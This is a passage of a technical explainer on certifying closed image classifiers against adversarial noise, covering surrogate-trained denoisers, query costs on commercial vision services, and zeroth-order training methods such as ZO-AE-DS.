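The CIFAR-10 scores at the larger radii are less impressive than they look. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a denoiser that always outputs the same image would score 10% at any radius the vote count allows. The surrogate-trained denoiser scores no better than that at radius 1.5 (10%) and hardly better at radius 1.0 (13%). On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a constant output would score 0.1%, so even the 4% at radius 1.5 reflects some real recognition.

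These results date from 2020, and later work has improved on the denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that Salman and colleagues' method still requires training a denoiser. From 2022, researchers also used diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, as ready-made denoisers.

### Why the surrogate costs more on CIFAR-10

Access to the real classifier raises certified accuracy by only one to four points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it raises certified accuracy by 11 points at radius 0.25 and by 21 points at radius 0.5, where the accuracy doubles.

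The comparison with retraining may explain part of this. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained through the classifier reaches 56% at radius 0.25, three points below the retrained classifier. Denoising can evidently preserve almost all the information the classifier uses if the denoiser is fitted to that classifier, and training on a surrogate gives a worse fit. On ImageNet, even the denoiser trained with full access is 19 points below retraining at radius 0.5. It and the surrogate-trained denoiser seem to share a limitation, perhaps an inability to restore lost detail, that access to the classifier does little to fix.

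Image size probably matters too. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels, so an animal's head may cover only a few dozen, while an object in an ImageNet photograph usually covers thousands. With few neighbouring pixels to average over, the denoiser's output on CIFAR-10 involves more guesswork, and classifiers can differ in which reconstructions they classify correctly. The rows without a denoiser are consistent with this explanation. At radius 0.25, the ImageNet classifier keeps 32% certified accuracy under noise, although it has a hundred times as many classes, while the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 7%.

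The CIFAR-10 classifier does not seem unusually hard to defend. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full-access version on CIFAR-10, training one denoiser through a ResNet-110 and another through VGG-16, which has a quite different design. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 51.7% with ResNet-110 and 51.4% with VGG-16. A denoiser can therefore work about equally well with either classifier when it is trained using that classifier's gradients. This suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from the mismatch between surrogate and target. A direct test would train denoisers on surrogates of varying similarity to a single target.

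The size of the gap is uncertain. At radius 0.25, Zhang and colleagues got 51.7% where Salman and colleagues got 56%, and at radius 0.5 they got 30% rather than 41%. They used one denoiser at every radius, while Salman and colleagues reported the best result for each, which may explain some of the difference. Compared with Zhang and colleagues' figures, the surrogate result is 7 points lower at radius 0.25 and 10 points lower at radius 0.5. The narrow ImageNet gap is uncertain for a different reason. The worked example in Salman and colleagues' code certifies 500 test images, and in a sample of that size a gap of two percentage points would be ten images.

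### Turning tags into votes

Salman and colleagues then applied the method to four commercial services: Microsoft's Azure, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Clarifai. Each service takes a picture and returns a list of descriptive tags with confidence scores. Randomized smoothing needs a single class for each copy, so somebody has to decide what counts as the answer. The code that Microsoft published with the paper does it as follows:

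1. Send the clean image to the service once, without a denoiser, and record the first tag on the list as the "true" class.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image, with σ = 0.25 by default, and cut off any values below 0 or above 1.
3. Denoise the copy, save it as an image file and send it to the service.
4. Count the first tag returned as the copy's vote. If the list is empty, count a vote for a class called "None".
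5. Certify from two batches of votes, following Cohen and colleagues' procedure.

Comments in the code give the batch sizes as 20 and 100, or 120 queries per image.

The proof still holds with the additional processing. Clipping extreme values and saving the image with rounded pixel values both happen after the noise is added, so they are part of the base classifier, which can be any function. The code also counts empty answers in the total, as a valid certificate requires.

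Because of the first step, the experiment measured consistency with the undefended service rather than accuracy. The services' tags do not match ImageNet's thousand classes, and the code does not use the ImageNet label. Microsoft's certification script instead counts a result as correct when the certified tag equals the service's own top tag for the clean picture. If a service labels an elephant a rhinoceros and keeps doing so under noise, the script records a success. The results therefore cannot be compared directly with the certified accuracies in the table above.

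Using only the first tag can also shrink the certified radius by splitting the vote among correct answers. A service might put "dog" first for one noisy copy, "pet" for the next and "mammal" for a third. A customer can avoid this by defining classes that suit the application before counting votes. For example, a marketplace that screens for weapons could reduce every response to a yes or no according to whether "weapon" appears anywhere on the list with a confidence above 50%. The theorem also covers this rule, and the certificate would then apply to the decision the marketplace actually makes. A certificate for a first tag of "table" would not guarantee that an attacker can't remove "weapon" from third place.

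### What 120 queries can prove, and what they cost

At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the 100 votes in the second batch can certify a radius of at most 0.38. To certify 0.25, at least 95 of the 100 copies must return the same tag. The true share needed is only 84%, and the other 11 points allow for sampling error. With 1,000 votes, about 88% would be enough. To certify 0.32, the average length of Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet attacks, 99 of the 100 copies must agree.

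In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed label detection at $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed it at $1.50 per thousand images, after a free first thousand each month. The table applies these rates to one image and ignores free allowances.

| Copies in the two batches | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 | AWS | Google Cloud |
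|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 100 | 0.38 | $0.12 | $0.18 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.62 | $1.10 | $1.65 |
| 100 and 10,000 | 0.80 | $10.10 | $15.15 |
| 100 and 100,000 | 0.95 | $100.10 | $150.15 |

The second row uses the published script's default batch sizes. It looks like the best value, since it raises the limit by almost two thirds for about a dollar more at AWS. Raising the limit by a further 0.18 costs another nine dollars and benefits only images with almost unanimous votes.

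Certifying a test set of 500 images with 120 queries per image costs $60 at AWS. With 100,100 queries per image, it costs about $26,000 at AWS and $52,500 at Google Cloud. These totals include both companies' volume discounts and assume that all the queries are made in one month. Since 500 images is a modest sample for estimating how often a defence works, cost limits what an outside researcher can verify about these services at large radii.

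The code saves every response, and a separate offline mode recomputes the predictions and radii from the saved files. Anyone with those files can check the arithmetic or apply a different α without paying again, but they cannot use them to learn how the service behaves today.

### When the provider changes the model

A certificate covers only the system that produced the votes, and a provider can replace that system entirely, as Azure shows. The published code calls version 2.1 of Azure's Computer Vision interface. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that versions 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 would stop accepting calls after September 13, 2026. Braintree's *Computer Vision retires in September* (2026), a vendor's summary of Microsoft's retirement schedule, lists the same end date for version 2.1. Microsoft also plans to retire the entire image-analysis product in September 2028 and suggests several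 replacements, including its generative AI models. A customer who relied on a certificate from the 2020 experiment would have to certify a different product.

Updates to the model behind an unchanged web address are harder to deal with than a retirement with a known date, because the customer may not know that the old certificates have lapsed. An update can also happen partway through a count, which breaks the confidence bound's assumption that every vote comes from the same system. Suppose the old model gives the same tag to all of the first 80 copies in the second batch, and the new model gives that tag to 15 of the last 20. The total is 95 out of 100, enough to certify a radius of 0.25. But if the new model's true share is 75%, the formula supports a radius of at most 0.17 for it.

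If the service normally gives the same answer to the same file, the customer can check for updates by saving some of the denoised copies with the tags they received and resending those copies from time to time. If an update changed the answer on 1% of such files, resending 300 of them would reveal at least one change about 95% of the time, for 30 cents at AWS. Finding no differences makes a large change unlikely but does not prove that the model is the same, and an update might affect only a kind of picture that the customer did not keep.

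Some certificates can remain valid at a smaller radius after a small model update. If the new model gives a different answer on a share s of the noisy copies of an image, the top class's share falls by at most s, so the new radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - s)$, as long as $p_A - s$ is above one half. With σ = 0.25, a lower bound of 0.933 on $p_A$ and s = 0.02, the radius falls from 0.38 to 0.34. A customer could therefore rely on somewhat less than the full radius to allow for updates. But nobody can bound s before an unannounced update, and measuring it afterwards takes nearly as many queries as certifying again.

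The remaining option is to certify each important image at the moment of use. The guarantee then covers the service as it was during those few minutes, which is also when the customer acts on the answer. For test-set figures, the customer should record the date and version and repeat the test regularly. A surrogate-trained denoiser may not need retraining after an update, because it was never fitted to the old model.

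### How much a defender must know to choose a surrogate

Zhang and colleagues object that choosing a surrogate requires some knowledge of the closed model's type and function. Salman and colleagues knew which dataset and classes the target had learned in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, but a real customer may know neither.

The objection is weaker when it concerns the model's architecture, because the commercial services do not reveal theirs and the method ran on all four without it. A badly chosen surrogate can make the votes disagree, which the customer will notice, but it cannot produce a false certificate. The customer can therefore compare surrogates by training one denoiser on each of five candidates, putting each denoiser in front of the closed model and certifying 100 pictures with 120 queries per picture. At AWS's price, this costs $60 in total. The closed model's answers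 on the clean pictures can again serve as the labels. The customer should then test the winning denoiser on fresh pictures, because the best of five scores is partly luck.

Customers usually know what the model they bought does. The hospital knows that its sealed network reads, say, chest scans, and is more likely to have difficulty finding a suitable open model for them. A surrogate trained on everyday photographs could do harm here, because it rewards the denoiser for keeping the outlines of animals and furniture and might let it smooth away a faint shadow that the diagnosis depends on. Zhang and colleagues' objection is strongest in such a case, and Salman and colleagues tested only everyday images.

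The hospital could fall back on mean squared error, which needs no surrogate, and train the denoiser on its own archive of scans. It could also have the closed model label the archive, at one query per scan, and train a rough surrogate on those labels. The surrogate only has to respond to the same features as the closed model, so training it may take far fewer queries than training a faithful copy. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Salman and colleagues tried this.

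Zhang and colleagues also left surrogate-trained denoisers out of their experiments. They compared their query-based method with denoisers trained on the target's exact gradients and with a simpler query-based version, reasoning that only the simpler version worked under the same restriction. Their results therefore cannot show how much a defender loses by using a poorly matched surrogate, or how poor the match must be before it is better to estimate gradients from the closed model's scores.

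## Training the denoiser from queries alone

A defender with no suitable surrogate can use zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the missing gradient from the closed model itself. The defender changes the cleaned image slightly, sends it to the model again and measures how much the loss changes. Zhang and colleagues say they were the first to train a defence this way. Their straightforward version barely worked. A second version, which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it, performed almost as well as training with exact gradients on small images, but it took billions of queries.

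### Estimating a gradient from scores

The cleaned image z has d values, and ℓ(z) is its stability loss. One query that returns the model's class probabilities is enough to compute ℓ(z), but training also requires the gradient of ℓ, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the d values.

The coordinate-wise gradient estimate (CGE) changes one value at a time:

$$\hat\nabla \ell(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\ell(z+\mu e_i) - \ell(z)}{\mu}\, e_i.$$

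Here $e_i$ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and μ is a small step, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.005. If the loss is 0.7000 at z and 0.7004 after the first value of z rises by 0.005, the first slope is 0.0004/0.005 = 0.08. The estimate takes d + 1 queries for each noisy image, which is 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

The randomized gradient estimate (RGE) changes every value at once, along q random directions:

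$$\hat\nabla \ell(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d}{\mu}\big(\ell(z+\mu u_i) - \ell(z)\big)\, u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction. The estimate takes q + 1 queries, and the defender can choose any q. Using fewer queries makes the estimate less accurate, because each difference measures the slope along only one direction. The estimate includes the factor d because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient's squared length.

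### How wrong the random estimate is

A linear loss, $\ell(z) = g^T z$, shows how the error depends on d and q. Its gradient is g everywhere, and the estimate from one direction u is

$$v = d\,(g^T u)\,u.$$

Since u favours no direction, the average of $uu^T$ is the identity matrix divided by d. The average of v is therefore g, so the estimate is right on average. To find its spread, note that u has length 1, so the squared length of v is $d^2 (g^T u)^2$. The average of $(g^T u)^2$ is $\|g\|^2/d$, which makes the average squared length $d\|g\|^2$. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a variance of $(d-1)\|g\|^2$, and averaging q independent directions divides it by q:

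$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\nabla\ell - g\|^2 = \frac{d-1}{q}\,\|g\|^2.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. With q = 192, the factor is about 16, so the error is typically four times as long as the gradient. The estimate therefore points roughly 76 degrees away from the true gradient, where 90 degrees would carry no information. If z held only 192 values, the same 192 directions would reduce the factor to about 1 and the angle to about 45 degrees.

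CGE is exact on a linear loss. At q = d, CGE and RGE use the same number of queries, but RGE's independent random directions overlap, so it measures some parts of the gradient repeatedly and others hardly at all. CGE's coordinate directions are perpendicular and span the whole space, so it measures each part of the gradient once.

On a curved loss, both estimates have another error, because the slope changes between z and the point a step away. Shrinking μ reduces this error, but it also shrinks the difference between the two losses, until rounding in the model's scores hides it.

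CGE also does better in practice. In *DeepZero*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained small convolutional networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, estimating the slope for each of the network's own weights. With the same number of queries for both methods, CGE reached test accuracy comparable to training with exact gradients, while RGE fell well short. RGE's random directions were Gaussian instead of having length 1, which changes the factor d − 1 in the formula to d + 1 and makes no practical difference.

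### Passing the estimate back through the denoiser

Let a be the estimated gradient with respect to the cleaned image. It replaces the factor that the defender cannot compute, so the gradient with respect to the denoiser's parameters is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell \approx \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{T} a, \qquad z = D_\theta(x+\varepsilon).$$

Computing the matrix $\partial z/\partial\theta$ in full would be wasteful. For a denoiser with half a million parameters and 3,072 outputs, it would contain about 1.5 billion numbers for each image. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by treating a as a fixed list of numbers and taking its inner product with the denoiser's output. The result, $a^T D_\theta(x+\varepsilon)$, is a single number, and its gradient with respect to θ is exactly the product above. Standard deep-learning software computes that gradient in one backward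 pass. For each noisy image, a training step runs as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to a clean image and run the denoiser to get z.
2. Query the model at z and at the slightly changed copies of z.
3. Combine the differences in loss into a.
4. Compute the inner product of a and z, hold a fixed, and backpropagate through the denoiser.
5. Update the denoiser's parameters.

The number of queries depends on the length of z, not on the size of the denoiser. A defender who changed the denoiser's weights directly and measured the loss would have to work in half a million dimensions instead of 3,072.

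Zhang and colleagues minimise the mean squared error plus a weighted stability loss. The gradient of the mean squared error can be computed exactly, without any queries.

### The direct version fails

Zhang and colleagues first applied RGE directly to the cleaned image, a method they call zeroth-order denoised smoothing (ZO-DS). The closed model was a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, and the denoiser was DnCNN, a standard convolutional network for removing noise. They considered CGE's 3,073 queries per noisy image too many, so they used 192 random directions.

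At radius 0.5, the denoiser trained from queries alone gave a certified accuracy of 5.06%, compared with 30.22% for the same kind of denoiser trained with exact gradients. Accuracy before any attack was also lower, at 44.81% compared with 71.80%. Salman and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 3% at that radius on CIFAR-10 without a denoiser.

Training can tolerate noisy gradients because errors partly cancel over a batch of images and over many steps, provided that each step is small. Zhang and colleagues cut the initial learning rate for ZO-DS to a tenth of the usual value to keep training stable, but smaller steps also slow progress. Using more queries brought diminishing returns. Going from 20 directions to 100 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 0.60% to 4.78%, but going from 100 to 192 added only 0.28 points, although it nearly halved the gradient variance.

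The paper's tables lack a useful comparison with a denoiser trained on mean squared error alone, which needs no queries and is what a customer without a surrogate would otherwise use. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the queries in ZO-DS improved the denoiser or the noisy estimates made it worse.

### An autoencoder between the denoiser and the model

The variance formula suggests two remedies: raise q, which costs queries, or lower d. Zhang and colleagues lower d with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and rebuild it. The encoder E turns an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder G turns the code back into an image. They took the idea from an attack that searches for adversarial examples in such a code. The robustified model, which they name ZO-AE-DS, is

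$$R(f)(x) = f\big(G(E(D_\theta(x)))\big).$$

The defender owns G and could compute its gradients, but treats it as part of the black box. The black box is then f′(z) = f(G(z)), where z is now the code E(D(x + ε)) instead of the cleaned image. To estimate a slope, the defender changes one number in the code, decodes the result into a full-size picture and sends it to the service. On CIFAR-10 the code has 192 numbers, so CGE becomes practical, at 193 queries per noisy image.

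Moving the estimate to the code loses no information that the denoiser and encoder could use in training. G stays fixed, so they can change the final image only by changing the code, and the slopes in the code are all they need. However, the closed model now receives only images that G can build from a short code, so any detail missing from the code is lost.

The table shows how much the code compresses each kind of image. The last two columns give the variance factor (d − 1)/q for random directions when q equals the length of the code.

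| Dataset | Values per image | Numbers in the code | Factor without autoencoder | Factor with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 192 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 16 | 1 |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 576 | 48 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 150,528 | 1,152 | 131 | 1 |

The certificate stays valid because the autoencoder becomes part of the base classifier. The autoencoder also adds no queries when the customer predicts or certifies, because each noisy copy still reaches the service as one image.

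### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the defender trains E and G together on clean images to minimise the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. This stage does not use the closed model, so all the gradients are exact.

In the second stage, the defender freezes the decoder G and trains the denoiser and encoder on the denoised-smoothing loss, using queries to estimate the gradient of its stability part. The encoder needs further training because it was first trained on clean images and now receives imperfectly denoised ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with exact gradients, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 35.68% when only the denoiser was trained, 38.50% when the encoder was trained too, and 38.88% when all three parts were trained. Freezing the decoder therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.38 percentage points. A query-only defender has to freeze it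 anyway, because the estimated gradient starts at the decoder's input and passes back only through the encoder and denoiser.

A defender might also want to train the denoiser on mean squared error beforehand, which is free, and use queries only for fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments this gave worse results than starting the denoiser from random parameters:

| Radius | Denoiser trained from scratch | Denoiser pre-trained, then fine-tuned |
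|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.23 | 59.74 |
| 0.25 | 54.87 | 42.61 |
| 0.5 | 35.50 | 26.26 |
| 0.75 | 16.37 | 11.13 |

They suggest that pre-training leaves the denoiser in a poor local optimum, where every small change to the parameters increases the loss even though much better parameters exist. This is plausible, since small changes may not restore the texture that training on squared error smooths away.

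But the two schedules also differed in ways that favour training from scratch. Training from scratch ran for 600 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 10⁻³ for at least the first 200. Fine-tuning ran for 200 passes, began at 10⁻⁵, and cut the rate tenfold every 40 passes. The rate was 10⁻⁹ for the last 40, so the denoiser had practically stopped changing. The pre-trained denoiser may have had too little chance to learn from the classifier. A comparison with equal schedules would be valuable, because successful fine-tuning in 200 passes would save two thirds of the queries.

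### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the ResNet-110's certified accuracy in per cent. At radius 0, this is the smoothed classifier's accuracy before any attack. "Retrained" means that Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier itself on noisy images.

| Method | Gradient | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | exact | 76.44 | 60.64 | 41.19 | 21.11 |
| Denoiser | exact | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
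| Denoiser and autoencoder | exact | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| ZO-DS | RGE, q = 20 | 19.50 | 3.89 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| ZO-DS | RGE, q = 100 | 41.38 | 18.05 | 4.78 | 0.32 |
| ZO-DS | RGE, q = 192 | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
| ZO-AE-DS | RGE, q = 20 | 42.72 | 29.57 | 17.85 | 8.52 |
| ZO-AE-DS | RGE, q = 100 | 58.61 | 40.96 | 24.28 | 9.45 |
| ZO-AE-DS | RGE, q = 192 | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 | 10.89 |
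| ZO-AE-DS | CGE, q = 192 | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |

With the autoencoder and CGE, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises from the direct version's 5.06% to 35.50%. Exact gradients through the same autoencoder give 38.50%, so estimating the gradients lowers accuracy by only three percentage points. Estimating them from random directions in the autoencoder's code, with the same number of queries, gives 27.84%. The variance formula predicts CGE's advantage, since even with a factor of 1, the error in the random-direction estimate is as large as the gradient itself.

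Lower variance explains only part of ZO-AE-DS's advantage over ZO-DS. With 20 random directions, ZO-AE-DS has a variance factor of about 10, not far below the 16 of ZO-DS with 192. The two are also about equally accurate before any attack, at 42.72% and 44.81%. At radius 0.5, however, certified accuracy is 17.85% for ZO-AE-DS and 5.06% for ZO-DS. When ZO-AE-DS is right, its votes agree strongly enough for a useful certificate far more often than those of ZO-DS. The autoencoder itself seems to make the votes more consistent, apart from any effect it has on the gradients.

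The noise level behind these figures is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues state σ² = 0.25, which would mean σ = 0.5, but their results look like those for σ = 0.25. Their retrained classifier scores 76% before any attack and 41% at radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reported 77% and 42% for the same method at σ = 0.25, and their accuracy before any attack fell to 47% at σ = 1.0. Most likely, σ was 0.25 and the square is a mistake. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the released code first, because a denoiser trained for one noise level has not learned to clean inputs at another.

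### How estimated gradients can beat exact ones

ZO-AE-DS certifies more images than the denoiser trained with exact gradients (35.50% against 30.22% at radius 0.5). Estimated gradients cannot be more informative than exact ones, so the advantage must come from another difference between the methods. Only ZO-AE-DS has an autoencoder, and when Zhang and colleagues added one to the baseline, exact gradients gave better results at every radius.

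They describe the autoencoder as an extra smoothing operation. Suppose the denoiser turns two noisy copies of a frog into pictures with slightly different skin texture. A code of 192 numbers has little room for such differences, so the two decoded pictures are more alike than the two denoised ones, and the classifier is more likely to give them the same label. This agreement helps certification, especially at large radii, where nearly all the votes must match.

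The autoencoder also adds layers to the defence, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments with another classifier, VGG-16, suggest that a bigger denoiser alone would not have done as well. A wider DnCNN without an autoencoder reached 31.52% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, only slightly better than the standard DnCNN's 30.21%. Adding an autoencoder to the standard DnCNN gave 34.60% with exact gradients and 34.39% with CGE. Widening the DnCNN is a limited test, though, because an autoencoder adds depth and its own pre-training as well as a bottleneck.

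ZO-AE-DS's advantage also depends on the baseline. Salman and colleagues' best denoiser trained with full access to the model reached 41% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, against 36% for ZO-AE-DS, so training a denoiser from queries has not overtaken white-box training in general.

### Larger images

STL-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but its images are 96 by 96 pixels, and few of them are labeled. The closed model was a ResNet-18 with 76.6% accuracy on clean, unsmoothed images. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to use all of ImageNet, so they used a ten-class subset with 38,472 training images and 1,500 test images of 224 by 224 pixels. The ImageNet figures below are not comparable with Salman and colleagues' results on a thousand classes, which is a much harder task.

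| Dataset and method | Gradient | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, denoiser | exact | 53.36 | 35.83 | 21.61 | 9.86 |
| STL-10, denoiser and autoencoder | exact | 54.26 | 43.99 | 34.85 | 25.56 |
| STL-10, ZO-DS | RGE, q = 576 | 38.60 | 21.50 | 9.58 | 3.29 |
| STL-10, ZO-AE-DS | CGE, q = 576 | 45.67 | 35.78 | 26.70 | 17.91 |
| ImageNet subset, denoiser | exact | 89.33 | 81.67 | 68.87 | 49.80 |
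| ImageNet subset, denoiser and autoencoder | exact | 71.07 | 63.40 | 53.60 | 42.87 |
| ImageNet subset, ZO-AE-DS | CGE, q = 1,152 | 63.60 | 52.80 | 43.13 | 32.73 |

On STL-10, the method again beats the plain denoiser with exact gradients at radii 0.5 and 0.75, but is almost eight points less accurate than that denoiser before any attack. Adopting the method would lower a customer's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.6% to 45.7%, which few customers would accept unless attacks were common.

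On the ImageNet subset, the autoencoder does more harm than good. Even with exact gradients, it cuts accuracy before any attack from 89.33% to 71.07%. It compresses every 130 numbers in the image into one, compared with every 16 on CIFAR-10, so it discards detail that the classifier needs. Estimating the gradients lowers accuracy further, to 63.60%. At radius 0.5, the autoencoder accounts for about 15 of the 26 percentage points lost, and gradient estimation accounts for the rest.

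The loss from estimation also grows with the size of the code. At radius 0.5 it is 3 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on STL-10 and 10 on the ImageNet subset. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak STL-10 result to the variance of the estimates and the small training set. Variance is an odd explanation for CGE, which uses no random directions. The error from the finite step seems a better explanation, because each number in the code adds a small error, and a code of 1,152 numbers has six times as many of these errors as a code of 192.

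They also report a run with 1,152 random directions on the ImageNet subset, which reached 11.67% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Their table labels the run ZO-AE-DS, but their text describes a comparison with ZO-DS. The result looks more like ZO-DS, because the difference here is 31 points, while replacing CGE with random directions in the code lowered ZO-AE-DS's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points at the same radius.

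A longer code would preserve more detail, but CGE needs one more query for each number added to the code. This tradeoff between image quality and training queries gets worse as images grow. Chen and colleagues later dropped the autoencoder, kept the budget of 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, and reached a certified accuracy of 61.80% at radius 0.5 on the same subset.

### Image reconstruction, tested by attack

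Some closed models return an image instead of a class. In medical imaging, for example, a network may reconstruct a scan from incomplete measurements, and a small change in its input can distort the result. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of task on MNIST digits. They took a limited set of linear measurements of each digit, converted them into a rough image and fed it to a reconstruction network.

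The vote-counting theorem does not apply here, because the network returns no classes to count. The experiments measured robustness by attacking the system with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. Each step moves the input a little in the direction that most increases the error, then pulls it back if the total change exceeds the allowed length. The table gives the root mean squared error between the reconstruction and the true digit, where lower is better, and structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

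| Method | Error, no attack | Error, length 1 | Error, length 4 | Similarity, no attack | Similarity, length 1 | Similarity, length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.112 | 0.346 | 0.596 | 0.888 | 0.417 | 0.014 |
| Denoiser, exact gradients | 0.143 | 0.168 | 0.331 | 0.781 | 0.703 | 0.337 |
| ZO-DS, q = 192 | 0.197 | 0.217 | 0.356 | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder, exact gradients | 0.139 | 0.162 | 0.329 | 0.792 | 0.717 | 0.341 |
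| ZO-AE-DS, q = 192 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.330 | 0.790 | 0.718 | 0.339 |

ZO-AE-DS roughly halves the error under an attack of length 1, but its reconstructions are slightly worse without an attack. Its results nearly match those from exact gradients. The digits are an easy case for it because the code keeps one number for every four in the image. ZO-DS is the worst of the defences, but it falls less far behind here than on CIFAR-10, as expected with a variance factor of 4 instead of 16.

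These results are weaker evidence than the certified accuracies, because a stronger attack than this one could do more damage.

### Nearly six billion queries

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With 600 passes and 193 evaluations per image in each pass, training ZO-AE-DS takes

$$50{,}000 \times 600 \times 193 \approx 5.8 \text{ billion queries}.$$

Labelling the clean images adds 50,000 queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, before any volume discount, all the queries together would cost 5.8 million dollars. The same number of queries would be enough to certify about 58,000 images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each.

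Zhang and colleagues could run this experiment because they had the classifier on their own graphics processor. They evaluated it an average of about 5,500 times per second over roughly 12 days of training. A remote service that answered 100 requests per second would need almost two years to complete the same number of evaluations.

A defender can save queries in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues' results show the drawbacks of some of them. Every row of the table assumes 600 passes over CIFAR-10.

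| Estimate | Evaluations per image and pass | Total | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random directions in a 192-number code | 21 | 0.6 billion | 17.85% |
| Every coordinate of a 96-number code | 97 | 2.9 billion | 37.09% with exact gradients; not measured with queries |
| Every coordinate of a 192-number code | 193 | 5.8 billion | 35.50% |
| Every coordinate of the image | 3,073 | 92 billion | not measured |

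Halving the size of the code looks like the best way to reduce queries. It would halve their number, and with exact gradients it lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only 1.4 points. Larger images need more queries. A single pass over the ImageNet subset takes 44 million, more than four times as many as a pass over CIFAR-10, although the subset has fewer training images.

The hospital with a sealed diagnostic network is in a better position than the customer of a paid service, because its queries take time but no money. Training on 1,000 scans for 600 passes with a 192-number code would take 116 million queries, or about two weeks if the network processed 100 images per second. However, 1,000 scans may not be enough, and such a short code might lose a faint shadow on a scan. The results on the ImageNet subset suggest that this loss of detail is a serious risk for detailed images.

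### What the model has to return

Unlike certification, this kind of training needs scores, not just labels, because a step of 0.005 almost never changes the label. The defender needs the score of the class that the model assigned to the clean image. A service that returns only its five highest-scoring tags may omit that class when the denoiser has done badly, which is when the training signal matters most.

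The scores also have to be precise. If a service rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth of a per cent, the difference between two answers can be off by up to 0.001. Dividing by a step of 0.005 turns this into an error of up to 0.2 in the slope of the probability. A service that adds a little randomness to its scores would cause similar errors.

Image files cause a similar problem with the inputs. In ZO-DS, a step of length 0.005 spread over 3,072 values changes each one by about a fortieth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, so saving the picture as an ordinary file would erase almost all of the change. With an autoencoder, the size of the change depends on how strongly the decoder responds to its code, but small differences between decoded pictures can vanish in the same way. A customer could use a larger μ to overcome both kinds of rounding, but this would increase the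 error from the curvature of the loss. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers ran alongside the denoiser, so their results do not show how well the method would work through a commercial interface.

### Queries or a surrogate

A customer who can find a reasonable surrogate avoids these demands. Salman and colleagues' surrogate-trained denoisers certified 45% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and 20% at radius 0.5. ZO-AE-DS did considerably better, at 55% and 36%, but the figures come from separate experiments, and only ZO-AE-DS had an autoencoder. With exact gradients, adding the autoencoder raised certified accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points at those radii. Part of ZO-AE-DS's advantage may therefore come from the autoencoder, which a customer could also train through a surrogate without querying the model. Neither group tested that combination.

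Updates to the closed model further weaken the case for training through queries. ZO-AE-DS fits the denoiser and encoder to one model, and if the provider replaces it, the customer may have to pay for some or all of the training again. This objection does not apply to a closed model that never changes, runs on the owner's premises and returns its probabilities. The main obstacle is then the detail lost in the encoder's compression.

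## A U-Net denoiser in place of the original one

The autoencoder made query-only training workable, but on larger images it discarded detail that the closed model needed. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Bangar and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces the original denoiser with a U-Net. It reports 77.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before any attack, using 192 queries per gradient estimate and no autoencoder, compared with 42.34% for the original denoiser. However, much of the improvement may come from an extra training loss, and a closed model may not return the outputs needed to compute it.

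### Carrying detail around the bottleneck

The original denoiser, DnCNN, is a plain stack of convolutional layers. The new one, RDUNet, is a U-Net, a design first used to outline structures in medical images. Its first five blocks extract features from the noisy image at progressively lower resolution, and the next four increase the resolution again. Skip connections copy features from each downsampling stage to the upsampling stage of the same size. The coarsest stage can respond to the whole image, while the skip connections carry edges and texture past it. The network outputs a correction, which the defender adds to the noisy image.

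Verma and colleagues place RDUNet alone in front of the model in ZO-RUDS, and RGE estimates the gradient at the cleaned image. In ZO-AE-RUDS, they add an autoencoder after RDUNet, and CGE estimates the gradient in the autoencoder's code, as in ZO-AE-DS.

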